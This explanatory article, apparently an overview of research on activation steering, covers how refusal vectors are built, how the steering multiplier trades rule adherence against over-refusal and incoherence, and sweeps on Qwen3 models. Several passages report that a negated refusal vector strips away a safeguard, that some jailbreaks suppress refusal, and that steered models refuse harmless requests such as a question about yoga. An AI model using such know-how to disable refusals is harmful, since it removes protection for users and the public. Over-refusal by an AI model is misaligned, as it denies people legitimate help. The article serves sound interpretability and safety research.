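# Activation Steering for Safety Rules in Language Models and the Choice of Steering Multiplier

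## How a steering vector is built and added

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs by adding a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state. This shifts the output towards some behaviour, such as a more cheerful tone or a greater readiness to refuse. Safety researchers care about it because many of the rules that developers want a model to follow require behaviour of this kind. For example, a public chatbot should decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a company's assistant should withhold salary records from staff who have no right to see them. Developers normally get such behaviour by further training or by writing the rule into the prompt, whereas steering changes neither the weights nor the prompt.

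The multiplier α, also called the coefficient, strength or factor, sets how strongly the vector affects the model. If α is too small, the rule has no effect, and if it is too large, the model refuses requests it should answer or stops writing coherent text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that researchers have proposed many ways to find a direction but understand much less about how far to move along it.

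### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta that much of this literature uses, that vector has 4,096 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP, which processes the result. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this out for one token; with x for its vector on entering a layer, the layer computes

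x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a vector inserted halfway through the model stays in the sum up to the output, along with whatever the later layers compute in response to it. Attention lets the residual stream at the last token draw on all the earlier text, which is why *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) records activations there.

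### Building a vector for one rule

Building a steering vector for a rule such as "decline requests for dangerous instructions" starts with writing pairs of examples that match except that one keeps the rule and the other breaks it. The standard method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each of their pairs starts from a multiple-choice question with two answers. A question for this rule might describe a user who wants to disable the carbon monoxide alarm in a neighbour's flat, where answer A declines and answer B begins to explain how. The researcher writes the question out twice, ending one copy with the letter of the declining answer and the other with the letter of the complying answer, so that the two texts differ in a single token.

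Next the researcher runs the model on both texts and records the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. Subtracting the complying recording from the declining one gives a difference for that pair. The steering vector is the average over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ is the activation on the text that keeps the rule and h⁻ the activation on the text that breaks it. This is the same as taking the mean of each group and subtracting one from the other, hence the name difference of means. The topic of the question and its wording are the same in both members of a pair, so they largely cancel. Quirks of single pairs shrink as the number of pairs grows. One nuisance does not cancel by itself: Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the last letter is A or B. The declining answer therefore has to be A in some questions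 and B in others, or the vector will partly encode a preference for a letter.

Building a steering vector doesn't take much data or computing. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) builds refusal vectors from 275 pairs, and uses another 92 to choose the settings and 91 for a final test. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one GPU.

Arditi and colleagues compared requests rather than answers. They recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. Contrasting the two sets gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position. Their refusal direction is the candidate that did best on separate validation examples, in a test that included how reliably it caused refusals when added.

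People loosely use "refusal vector" for the products of both recipes. A CAA vector captures the difference between declining and complying, whereas the vector of Arditi and colleagues captures the difference between processing a harmful request and processing a harmless one. The latter causes refusal because, in these models, representing a request as harmful leads to refusing it. But a model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal remains.

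### Adding the vector, and the choices this involves

Steering itself is one line. Each time the model processes a token at the chosen layer, the software replaces the residual stream h by

h ← h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The sign of α decides the direction of the push. A positive multiplier on the refusal vector produces more refusals and a negative one fewer, so a vector that someone made as a safeguard also works as a means of removing one.

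The effect of steering depends a good deal on the layer where the vector is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with α = 1 and α = −1 and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions for each behaviour. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Early layers contain little useful signal; in the smaller model, the recorded activations for refusing and complying separate visibly only from layer 10 onwards. The best depth differs between model families. Raj's procedure chose layers 11 to 16 out of 32 for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and layers 17 to 19 out of 28 for Qwen2.5.

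Methods also differ in which token positions they steer. CAA adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Arditi and colleagues add it at every position, including the prompt, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it throughout the input prompt. It is also possible to steer only one token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that such an edit still affects later text because later tokens attend to the edited one, whereas continued steering also changes each newly generated position directly. A forum post, *Calibrating Activation Vectors Using Norm*, compared steering at every token with steering at the last prompt token in four models. Steering every token changed behaviour more, but steering only the last prompt token kept the model stable over a wider range of strengths. An α of 2 is therefore a much larger intervention at every token than at one.

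### Where the method came from

CAA developed directly from Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Activation Addition uses one pair of prompts. In one example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. The model had been completing "I hate you because" with an insult, but after steering it completed the sentence with a declaration of love. They also steered GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, towards weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of its completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

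Panickssery and colleagues objected that a single pair works for some behaviours and prompts but fails for others, so they used hundreds of pairs. They applied these to seven behaviours, including refusal, in models that had already had safety training. Arditi and colleagues then showed that the refusal result generalises across models. Adding one vector at one layer led 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, to refuse harmless requests.

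Activation steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Steering with an adjustable multiplier also requires distance along that direction to correspond to intensity, so that a larger multiplier produces more refusal and a smaller one less. Tests support the assumption about direction better than the one about intensity. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found concept information almost entirely in the angle of the residual vector, and a fixed multiplier α rotates the vectors of different tokens by different angles. Plain addition also doesn't adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, so a request the model was about to refuse anyway gets the same added vector as any other. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*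 (2024) identifies this weakness in CAA.

### Why the multiplier means little on its own

If one paper uses α = 2 and another uses α = 10, readers can't tell from those values alone which steering is stronger, for two reasons.

The vectors differ in length, and researchers handle this in several ways. Arditi and colleagues do not rescale the vector after the subtraction, so α = 1 moves the average harmless request exactly onto the average harmful one. Aparin and Gaintseva rescale every vector to length 1. Panickssery and colleagues equalise lengths across behaviours but not across layers, and Raj rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length.

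The residual stream has no standard length either. It is a running sum, so it tends to get longer with depth. If every step added an independent vector of the same length, the sum after n steps would be √n times that length. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new model that divides by √n for this reason, to keep the stream at a constant size. Most models have no such correction. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2-XL, or nearly fivefold in total. In some of the models they checked, though, the stream shrank across some layers.

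The length of the stream matters because each attention step and each MLP reads a normalised copy of it, rescaled to a standard size. An added vector makes itself felt in proportion to its share of the total. Raj therefore defines a relative strength,

η = |α| × (length of the steering vector) / (typical length of the residual stream at that layer)

where the typical length is an average over ordinary, unsteered text. Take a vector of length 8, a residual stream of length 40 and α = 2. The added vector has length 16, and η = 16/40 = 0.4. At a deeper layer where the residual stream has length 160, the same vector with the same α gives η = 16/160 = 0.1. Getting back to 0.4 at that layer would take α = 8. Raj does this sort of conversion when comparing layers, fixing η at 0.20 and working out the α that each layer needs.

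If the steering vector is perpendicular to the residual vector, adding it rotates the residual by an angle whose tangent is η. This angle is about 22 degrees for η = 0.4 and about 6 degrees for η = 0.1.

The example keeps the vector's length at 8 in both layers, which is correct when someone fixes the length or uses a vector from one layer in another. A vector built from a deeper layer's own activations will probably be longer, because those activations are longer, and this offsets some of the difference. For this reason, Panickssery and colleagues did not adjust vector lengths across layers, so as to keep what they call the "natural norm".

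η is a better unit than α, then, but it is still only a measure of dose. It rests on an average length, and Aparin and Gaintseva found that the length varies far more from text to text in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen, so the same η hides a wider spread of actual pushes. Nor does it tell anyone what the push will do. When Raj replaced the learned vectors with random ones of equal length, the target behaviours hardly moved. There is some sign that breakdown follows relative strength: the author of the forum post on calibration scaled the added vector to each layer's typical residual length, and all four models collapsed at three times the base setting. That is one informal experiment on four models, so it is suggestive and no more.

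### What a direction leaves out

A written rule has a condition, a required action and often exceptions. The update h ← h + αv has no condition, so it adds the same vector whether the user asks how to build a bomb or how to make pancakes.

Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, for three benefits of yoga for physical health. Without steering, the model listed them. With the refusal vector added, it produced a refusal stating that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful" and that poses can strain the body. The reply is fluent and gives a reason, but it has nothing to do with any rule that a developer would write.

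Better examples mostly cannot put a rule's exceptions into the vector. Suppose the rule is to decline requests for dangerous instructions unless they come from a verified safety officer, and one example pair in ten covers the exception. In an ordinary pair, keeping the rule means declining, and the difference between keeping and breaking it is some vector r. In an exceptional pair, keeping the rule means complying, so the difference is roughly −r. The average is about 0.9r − 0.1r = 0.8r, which has the same direction as r but is 20% shorter. Rescaling the vector to a standard length removes even the shortening. The words about the safety officer appear in both members of each exceptional pair, so they cancel too. An access rule would lose its condition on who may see a salary record in the same way.

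The vector keeps whatever the examples have in common, which ties it to their subject matter. Raj built one set of vectors for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, from questions about natural language processing and another from political questions, then tested each set on the other subject. The vector still had the intended effect in 14 of 16 cases, but the effect was weaker. Where a vector had a clear effect on its own subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect carried over to the other.

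Safety rules have a similar problem when a request involves more than one kind of harm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that combines a privacy violation with financial fraud, where a vector for one does not affect the other. On requests that mixed several kinds of harm, Qwen3-8B responded safely 81.7% of the time with CAA steering and 83.3% of the time without steering. With 628 prompts, a difference that small may well be noise, but steering did not improve the rate.

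Using narrower examples does not obviously help. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) extracted vectors from 11 sets of refusals, including refusals made on safety grounds, because the model lacked an ability, and because the request was unclear. The vectors pointed in measurably different directions, but adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing what it should not.

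### Adherence, rigidity and fluency

Judging a multiplier takes three separate measurements.

Rule adherence is how often the model does what the rule requires in cases the rule covers. For a refusal rule, Wang and colleagues measure it as the share of harmful prompts that get a safe response, as judged by another language model. Arditi and colleagues also use a test that takes less compute, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". They warn that this search does not check whether the reply is coherent, so a model that wrote "I'm sorry" over and over would pass.

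Rigidity is applying a rule where it does not belong, or giving stock answers whatever the user asked. With refusal rules, this means refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The yoga reply is a clear example. A test for over-refusal needs harmless prompts, preferably ones that look a little like harmful ones. Wang and colleagues take theirs from the safe half of XSTest, a standard prompt set for testing over-refusal.

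Fluency is how natural, coherent and free of repetition a text is. A common proxy is perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model; lower scores mean more predictable wording. Turner and colleagues used perplexity and separately checked whether the continuation was still relevant to the prompt, since fluent text can be off topic.

A larger multiplier α pushes harmful requests further towards refusal, as intended, but it also pushes harmless requests just as far and moves the residual stream away from the states the later layers learned to work with. Panickssery and colleagues first tried a wider range of multipliers, then narrowed it because both GPT-4 and human readers saw the quality of the text decline at the larger ones. A multiplier is usable only if the model follows the safety rule at a smaller α than the one at which it starts to over-refuse or produce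 broken text, and the way the vector is built does not guarantee this.

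## What mathematical analysis predicts as the multiplier grows

For a simplified language model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how fast a target behaviour becomes more likely, and how fast the model's predictions get worse, as α grows. They then compared the results with eleven real models. Their short derivation explains several effects that experimenters had observed but could not explain. It also shows which conclusions depend on assumptions that do not hold in real models.

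### A model simple enough to solve

There is no known formula for how the later layers of a transformer respond to an added vector, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze a simplified model that has no later layers. In this "unconstrained features model", each context c (the text so far) has its own vector h, which training can set to any value. A single matrix W converts h into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Steering adds αv to h just before W is applied. The justification for this simplification is that large models are flexible enough to fit almost any training data, so for some purposes it doesn't matter how they arrive at h.

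The analysis then needs two assumptions about the data and the training.

The analysis assumes that a concept is a set of tokens and that these sets don't overlap. The paper's toy vocabulary has nine tokens in three sets: lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. A context contains tokens from only one set, and each token has one probability after contexts from its own set and a lower one after all others. The letter "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since real text mixes concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a list of words. This is probably less of a problem for refusal than for most concepts, because refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases, whereas a rule about who may see a salary record has no such list.

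The other assumption is perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. The toy model nearly met this condition on one such dataset, reaching a loss of 1.3318 when the lowest possible was about 1.3317. For a large language model, the assumption is an idealisation.

### How steering reweights each token

Everything follows from one number per token, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call its log-odds. Take the positive contexts used to build the vector, which show the behaviour, and the negative ones, which don't. Then

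M(z) = (average of log p(z | c) over the positive contexts) − (the same average over the negative contexts)

If M(z) = 2, token z is typically e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable after a positive context as after a negative one. M is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

With perfect training, the logit of z in context c is log p(z | c) plus a constant shared by every token, and the softmax ignores shared constants. The steering vector v is a difference of means and W is linear, so W turns v into the mean positive logits minus the mean negative logits. For token z that difference is M(z), again up to a shared constant. Adding αv therefore changes the logit of z to

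log p(z | c) + αM(z)

and the softmax turns this into

p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) × e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of p × e^(αM) over all tokens)

Steering multiplies the probability of each token by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This result assumes perfect training but doesn't require non-overlapping sets.

Suppose only three tokens can come next. Two of them, "cannot" and "sorry", begin refusals and have M = 2 and M = 1. The third, "Sure", begins an answer and has M = −1. Without steering, the model begins an answer with probability 0.70. At α = 1, the three products are 0.10 × e² ≈ 0.739, 0.20 × e ≈ 0.544 and 0.70 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.258. Dividing each by their sum, 1.540, gives the third row of the table.

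| α | "cannot" | "sorry" | "Sure" | Any refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Equal increases in α multiply the odds between two tokens by the same factor. From α = 0 to α = 1, the odds of "cannot" against "Sure" rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and the next step multiplies them by about 20 again. The multiplier therefore reaches the end of its useful range sooner than it would if each step added a fixed amount of refusal.

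### Why most tokens rise and then fall

"Sorry" climbs from 0.20 to about 0.35 and then drops to 0.04, although steering favours it throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this pattern the bump and prove that nearly every token has one. As α increases, the probability of a token changes at the rate

p_α(z | c) × (M(z) − the current average of M)

where the average runs over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains as long as its M is above the average. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high M, which pulls the average up, and sooner or later the average overtakes every token except those with the very highest M. In the example the average starts at −0.3 and reaches 1, the value for "sorry", at α ≈ 0.88. "Sorry" peaks there, at 0.36. "Cannot" has the highest M and never stops rising, while "Sure" has the lowest and falls from the start.

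Tokens outside the target concept can gain probability at first, but they peak earlier than tokens inside it. In the example, a token with M = 0, which has nothing to do with refusing, would become slightly more probable until α ≈ 0.22 because the average starts below zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a possible "sweet spot" where unrelated tokens are already losing probability but the target tokens' probability has not yet collapsed onto one or two of them.

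The position of that range depends on the prompt. If the model had been much more likely to answer, with probabilities of 0.01 for "cannot", 0.02 for "sorry" and 0.97 for "Sure", then "sorry" would have peaked at α ≈ 1.76, twice the earlier value. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to adjust α to each prompt.

The bump also suggests that stock answers come from the extra steering, which mostly makes refusals more alike. Raising α from 1 to 4 increases the chance of some refusal only modestly, from 0.83 to nearly 1, but it increases the share of refusals that start with "cannot" from 58% to 96%.

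### The S-shaped rise of the target concept

The last column of the table adds up the probabilities of the refusal tokens, and this total never falls as α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept always rises with α along an S-shaped curve, slowly while the concept is improbable, fastest in the middle, and slowly again near certainty. The same increase in α therefore raises the probability of refusal much more for a request that the model might or might not refuse than for one it would almost certainly refuse without steering.

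This has an awkward consequence for refusal rules, which is easiest to see if every refusal token has M = 1 and every other token has M = −1. Steering then multiplies the odds of refusal by e^(2α) for every prompt. Take a disguised harmful request that the model refuses 30% of the time and a harmless one that it refuses 1% of the time:

| α | Harmful request refused | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|
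| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 7% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% |
| 3 | 99% | 80% |

In every row, the odds of refusing the harmful request are 42 times the odds of refusing the harmless one. A fixed vector moves both requests along the same curve, so a larger multiplier doesn't separate them any better. If the unsteered model had refused the harmless request only once in 10,000 times, α = 2 would have raised that rate to about 0.5%, and the rule would be quite usable. In this simplified setting, the width of the usable range of multipliers depends on how well the model separates the two kinds of request before steering.

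Aparin and Gaintseva point out that in real models the effect of a fixed α also varies with the length and direction of each token's residual vector. Suppose the steering direction has length 1, the residual vector starts perpendicular to it, and a token's concept score is the cosine of the angle between the steering direction and the steered vector. With α = 10, a token whose residual vector has length 10 scores 0.71 after steering, and one whose vector has length 40 scores 0.24. Those differences could make the rule more or less effective, depending on whether harmful requests have the shorter vectors.

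The theorem gives two outcomes for concepts other than the target. If all of a concept's tokens have a lower M than every token outside it, its probability falls steadily as α increases. If a concept contains neither the tokens with the highest M nor those with the lowest, its probability goes to zero at both extremes of α, whatever it does in between. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' formula and proof both give this limit, although they write in their discussion that the probability returns to its unsteered value. The limit must be zero because if "cannot" ends up with all the probability, none is left for other tokens.

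Steering hard towards one behaviour therefore crowds out every other behaviour, including ones a developer may also want, such as asking what the user meant. Park and colleagues had earlier proved that off-target concepts stay constant, under the stronger assumption that concept directions are perpendicular. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a simple reason to doubt that assumption. Three independent concepts can be perpendicular in three dimensions, but in two dimensions they have to overlap, so steering one changes the others. A model with 4,096 dimensions has more room, but it has to represent far more than 4,096 concepts.

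Such side effects are easy to miss. Researchers usually estimate how often a concept appears by counting it in sampled replies. If steering raises the chance of some unwanted behaviour from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a few hundred replies will probably contain no examples at either rate, so the measured curve will look flat.

### The cost in predictive accuracy

The theory measures damage to the model by cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to this number. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that steering raises the cross-entropy by

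½ × Var(M) × α², averaged over contexts

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, weighted by their unsteered probabilities. In the three-token example the mean of M is −0.3 and the mean of M² is 1.3, so the variance is 1.3 − 0.09 = 1.21 and the cost is about 0.6α².

The loss from steering has a term in α² but none in α, while the probability of refusal at first rises in direct proportion to α. In the example, the refusal probability rises from 30% to 35% at α = 0.1, with a loss of 0.006, and to 41% at α = 0.2, with a loss of 0.026. Doubling the multiplier roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the loss. On this account, weak steering offers a favorable trade-off that worsens as the multiplier grows.

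The damage from steering depends on the variance of M, so it differs between contexts. In a context where one neutral token has a probability of 99% and a refusal token with M = 2 has the remaining 1%, the damage is about 0.02α², thirty times less than in the example. Steering therefore does little damage in the middle of a familiar phrase. It does most of its damage where the model gives substantial probability to tokens that differ in M, such as at the first word of a reply to a borderline request.

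The formula is accurate only when α is near zero. In the example, it predicts 2.42 at α = 2, close to the exact value of 2.55. At α = 4 it predicts 9.7, but the exact value is 6.9 because the growth becomes linear.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance, but their conclusion assumes a perfectly trained model. Steering in any direction can only worsen a model that already fits its data perfectly, while a flawed model could in principle benefit from a small amount of steering. Cross-entropy is also hard to interpret for safety rules because it penalizes every departure from what the model learned, including intended ones. If people in the training data answer a dangerous question 70% of the time, a model that always declines will score badly on that question, even though the rule was meant to make it decline. An increase in cross-entropy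 is therefore informative about side effects only if it is measured on text to which the rule doesn't apply.

### Very large multipliers

In the simplified model, a very large α gives all the probability to the token or tokens with the highest M, and the cross-entropy grows without limit. Real transformers behave differently because they normalise. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the residual stream at the end of a steered transformer as

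h + αv + R(α)

where h is the unsteered stream at the steered layer and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Since those layers read only a normalised copy of the stream, R(α) has a maximum size however large α becomes. The term αv has no maximum. For large enough α it swamps the other two, and the final normalisation, which discards length, then leaves only the direction of v. The output becomes the same probability distribution for every prompt.

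At that point the model's output no longer depends on what the user asks. For "joy", the most probable next tokens at α = 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and for "evil" they included "terror" and "murderous".

The relative strength η roughly indicates how close the model is to this limit. If v is perpendicular to the residual vector, the steered residual vector at that layer is 45 degrees from v when η = 1 and less than 6 degrees from it when η = 10. Some information about the prompt survives at every finite setting, but little remains by η = 10. The theorem doesn't give the α at which a particular model becomes useless. In practice, collapse comes well before the limit, as in the informal forum experiment on calibration.

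As the multiplier grows, a real model's output settles into a fixed distribution, so its cross-entropy levels off instead of increasing indefinitely. A plateau in cross-entropy at large multipliers therefore doesn't show that the model has become robust to the vector.

### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models. They trained the smallest themselves, a one-layer network with 9 million parameters. The others were three sizes of GPT-2 and Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each concept, they used Gemma 3 12B to write 500 texts expressing it. They contrasted these with 500 texts that the steered model produced from an empty prompt or, in some runs, with 500 texts expressing the opposite. The twelve concepts included joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. None was refusal or a rule with a condition,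 so the theory has so far been applied to safety rules only by analogy.

The cross-entropy results fit the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, forming a U-shaped curve that flattened at the extremes, as predicted. When models were steered towards "evil", accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell as α increased.

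The bump also appeared in middle and late layers for most of the tokens in the plots. The plots cover the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200, which is a sensible way to find the tokens that eventually dominate but leaves the rest of the vocabulary largely untested. In early layers the curves had similar shapes, but the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept. In theory, the tokens with the highest M should dominate at large α. This was true when the vector was added at the last layer but generally false in the middle of the network, where people usually steer. M is therefore good for understanding the shape of the curves but not much use for predicting which words a given vector will end up producing.

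The S-curve has the weakest support. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". The curves were messier for lying than for joy, less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models, and erratic for early layers. For some settings, the most probable token was a full stop or a dash, and the model produced strings of punctuation instead of expressing the concept.

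When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the concept seemed to appear at low multipliers, recede and then return as the multiplier grew. They read the texts and found that weak steering had produced words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had marked as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt, with examples of gloomy but harmless text, removed most of the early spike. An automatic judge that scores refusals could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by counting a cautious answer as a refusal.

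The judge's standard also affects how to read the curves at large α. Its instructions were to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so a page of "joyful joyful laughter" would pass. The S-curve therefore tracks only whether the concept is present. A measure that also counted whether the reply was useful would have to fall again at large α, as the inverted-U curves in practical experiments do.

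Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the theory to suggest choosing α in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength before obvious breakdown, where a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output no longer depends on the prompt. The second is to search only below that strength for the α that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the loss of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, within a fixed limit. This advice is reasonable and easy to follow, though they do not test it as a procedure. A refusal rule also needs a separate limit on over-refusal. A model that politely declines every harmless request can still produce fluent output that depends on the prompt, and its measured quality on ordinary web text, which contains few requests, may barely fall.

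### Does more of the same vector mean more of the same behaviour?

Everything so far assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds and that a longer vector means more of the same behaviour. Hewitt (2026) tries to refute both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He takes two tenets from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Intensity as scaling" is the assumption about length, and "composition as addition" is the idea that a model represents two features together by the sum of their vectors.

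As a counterexample to the first tenet, Hewitt trained a single vector v and four multipliers so that adding α₁v steered the model towards only the first task, α₂v towards only the second, and so on. One of the tasks was negative sentiment, where the model has to answer an innocuous request, such as writing a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop, in a way that a judge model classifies as negative. As a counterexample to the second tenet, he trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task, but whose sum steered for a third task unrelated to either.

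If a refusal vector behaved like this, raising α from 2 to 4 would not increase refusal and might produce a different behavior. Nobody could have predicted this from the results at α = 2.

These vectors may be artefacts of the way Hewitt found them. He used gradient descent to adjust every number in the vector until it had the effect he wanted, and in a space with thousands of dimensions an optimiser can find many unusual solutions. A difference of means is only the difference between the model's average activations on two kinds of text. No one optimised it to change meaning at different lengths, so it may keep the same meaning as it grows.

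Hewitt anticipated this objection and doesn't accept it. He sees no reason to call a difference of means natural, since an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is itself an odd object that the model may never produce. He also sees little reason to dismiss vectors trained by gradient descent as unrepresentative, since they steer better than differences of means while preserving text quality. He thinks anyone who considers the distinction important should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

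Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break activations down into many separate features that people can often label. One could define a natural steering vector for a concept as one that contains the feature with that concept's label. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* on 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 in a vector's breakdown at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoders' imperfect labels may explain part of this failure, but the result still makes it hard to defend ordinary steering vectors by claiming that they match the model's own features.

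The reply is stronger as a point about evidence. Hewitt shows that vectors like this exist, which is enough to refute a universal claim, but he does not show that a vector built from refusal examples is one of them, and he grants that some directions may be truly linear. The checks on eleven models used differences of means over a very wide range of α, and in middle and late layers the favoured tokens stayed mostly on topic up to α = 200. However, those checks measured only the target concept, so they would not have detected an unrelated behaviour appearing at some value of α within that range.

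The exponential formula, which treats the model as linear up to the softmax, already allows small versions of both effects Hewitt found. Tokens with different M peak at different α, so several can become the most probable in turn as the same vector gets longer. Adding two vectors also adds their effects on the log-odds, which can favour a token that neither vector favours alone. Suppose tokens A, B and C start out equally probable, with M = 3, −3 and 2 under one vector and −3, 3 and 2 under another. The first vector raises A to 73%, and the second does the same for B. Under their sum the values are 0, 0 and 4, and C gets 96%. This example involves single tokens rather than whole tasks, and Hewitt interprets his own experiments as showing highly non-linear processing inside the network. Under either interpretation, the behaviour at one setting is a poor guide to the behaviour at another.

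Milder departures from linearity also occur without adversarially trained vectors. *Curveball Steering* (2026), which proposes moving activations along curves, studied corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It compared the displacement its method would apply to each activation with the usual difference of means. The displacements fell into several clusters pointing in different directions. A single straight vector can't match them all, so at any α it would leave some inputs understeered and push others partly sideways. The displacements come from the paper's own method, so they are stronger evidence about what that method does than about what steering the model requires.

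Hewitt's argument implies that interpolating between tested multipliers is risky. A vector that behaves well at α = 1 and α = 3 may still behave badly at α = 2, and any method that varies the strength during use will apply many untested values. Combining rules carries the same risk, so a developer with one tested vector for refusing weapons questions and another for withholding salary records needs to test their sum as if it were a new vector.

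## Sweeps of the multiplier on refusal and access rules

In a sweep, researchers keep the model, prompts and vector fixed, vary α, and count how often the model follows the rule and how often it misapplies it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports a sweep for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models from Alibaba. Refusal of unsafe requests rose with α, peaked at about 0.3 to 0.5, and then fell almost to zero. Refusal of safe requests also rose, reaching about 52% on XSTest in Qwen3-4B.

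### Refusal in two Qwen3 models

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, which can also serve as steering vectors. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and adding a multiple of that direction to the residual stream steers the model as a difference of means would.

To find a refusal feature, He and colleagues ran each model on one example, a refusal to explain how to hack into a secure computer system. They kept the features active on at least five tokens and chose the one that worked best. They then added its direction at layer 18 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, at every token position except the first. The table compares the models without steering and at the multipliers He and colleagues chose from their sweep. The mixed set combines everyday instructions with harmful requests from several collections.

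| Model and prompts | Unsafe refused, unsteered | Unsafe refused, steered | Safe refused, unsteered | Safe refused, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, XSTest | 60% | 76% | 4% | 10% |
| 1.7B, WildGuard | 26% | 40% | 4% | 18% |
| 1.7B, mixed set | 42% | 67% | 1% | 11% |
| 4B, XSTest | 69% | 95% | 3% | 52% |
| 4B, WildGuard | 41% | 55% | 4% | 31% |
| 4B, mixed set | 76% | 93% | 1% | 29% |

He et al. report peak refusal rates of 40–77% for the smaller model and 90–95% for the larger 4B model. The 90–95% range holds only for XSTest and the mixed set. On WildGuard, the largest of the three datasets, the 4B model still answered almost half of the unsafe requests.

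The larger model responded more strongly to steering, but on all three sets its refusal rate rose by more percentage points on safe requests than on unsafe ones. If one request in a hundred is unsafe and the mixed-set rates apply, then out of 10,000 requests, steering the 4B model would stop 17 more unsafe ones and turn away about 2,700 more harmless ones. He and colleagues wanted to show that the feature causes refusal, and they set out to make the model refuse whether or not a request was harmful. Their "optimal range" is therefore the range that produces the most refusals, not the best range for a safety rule.

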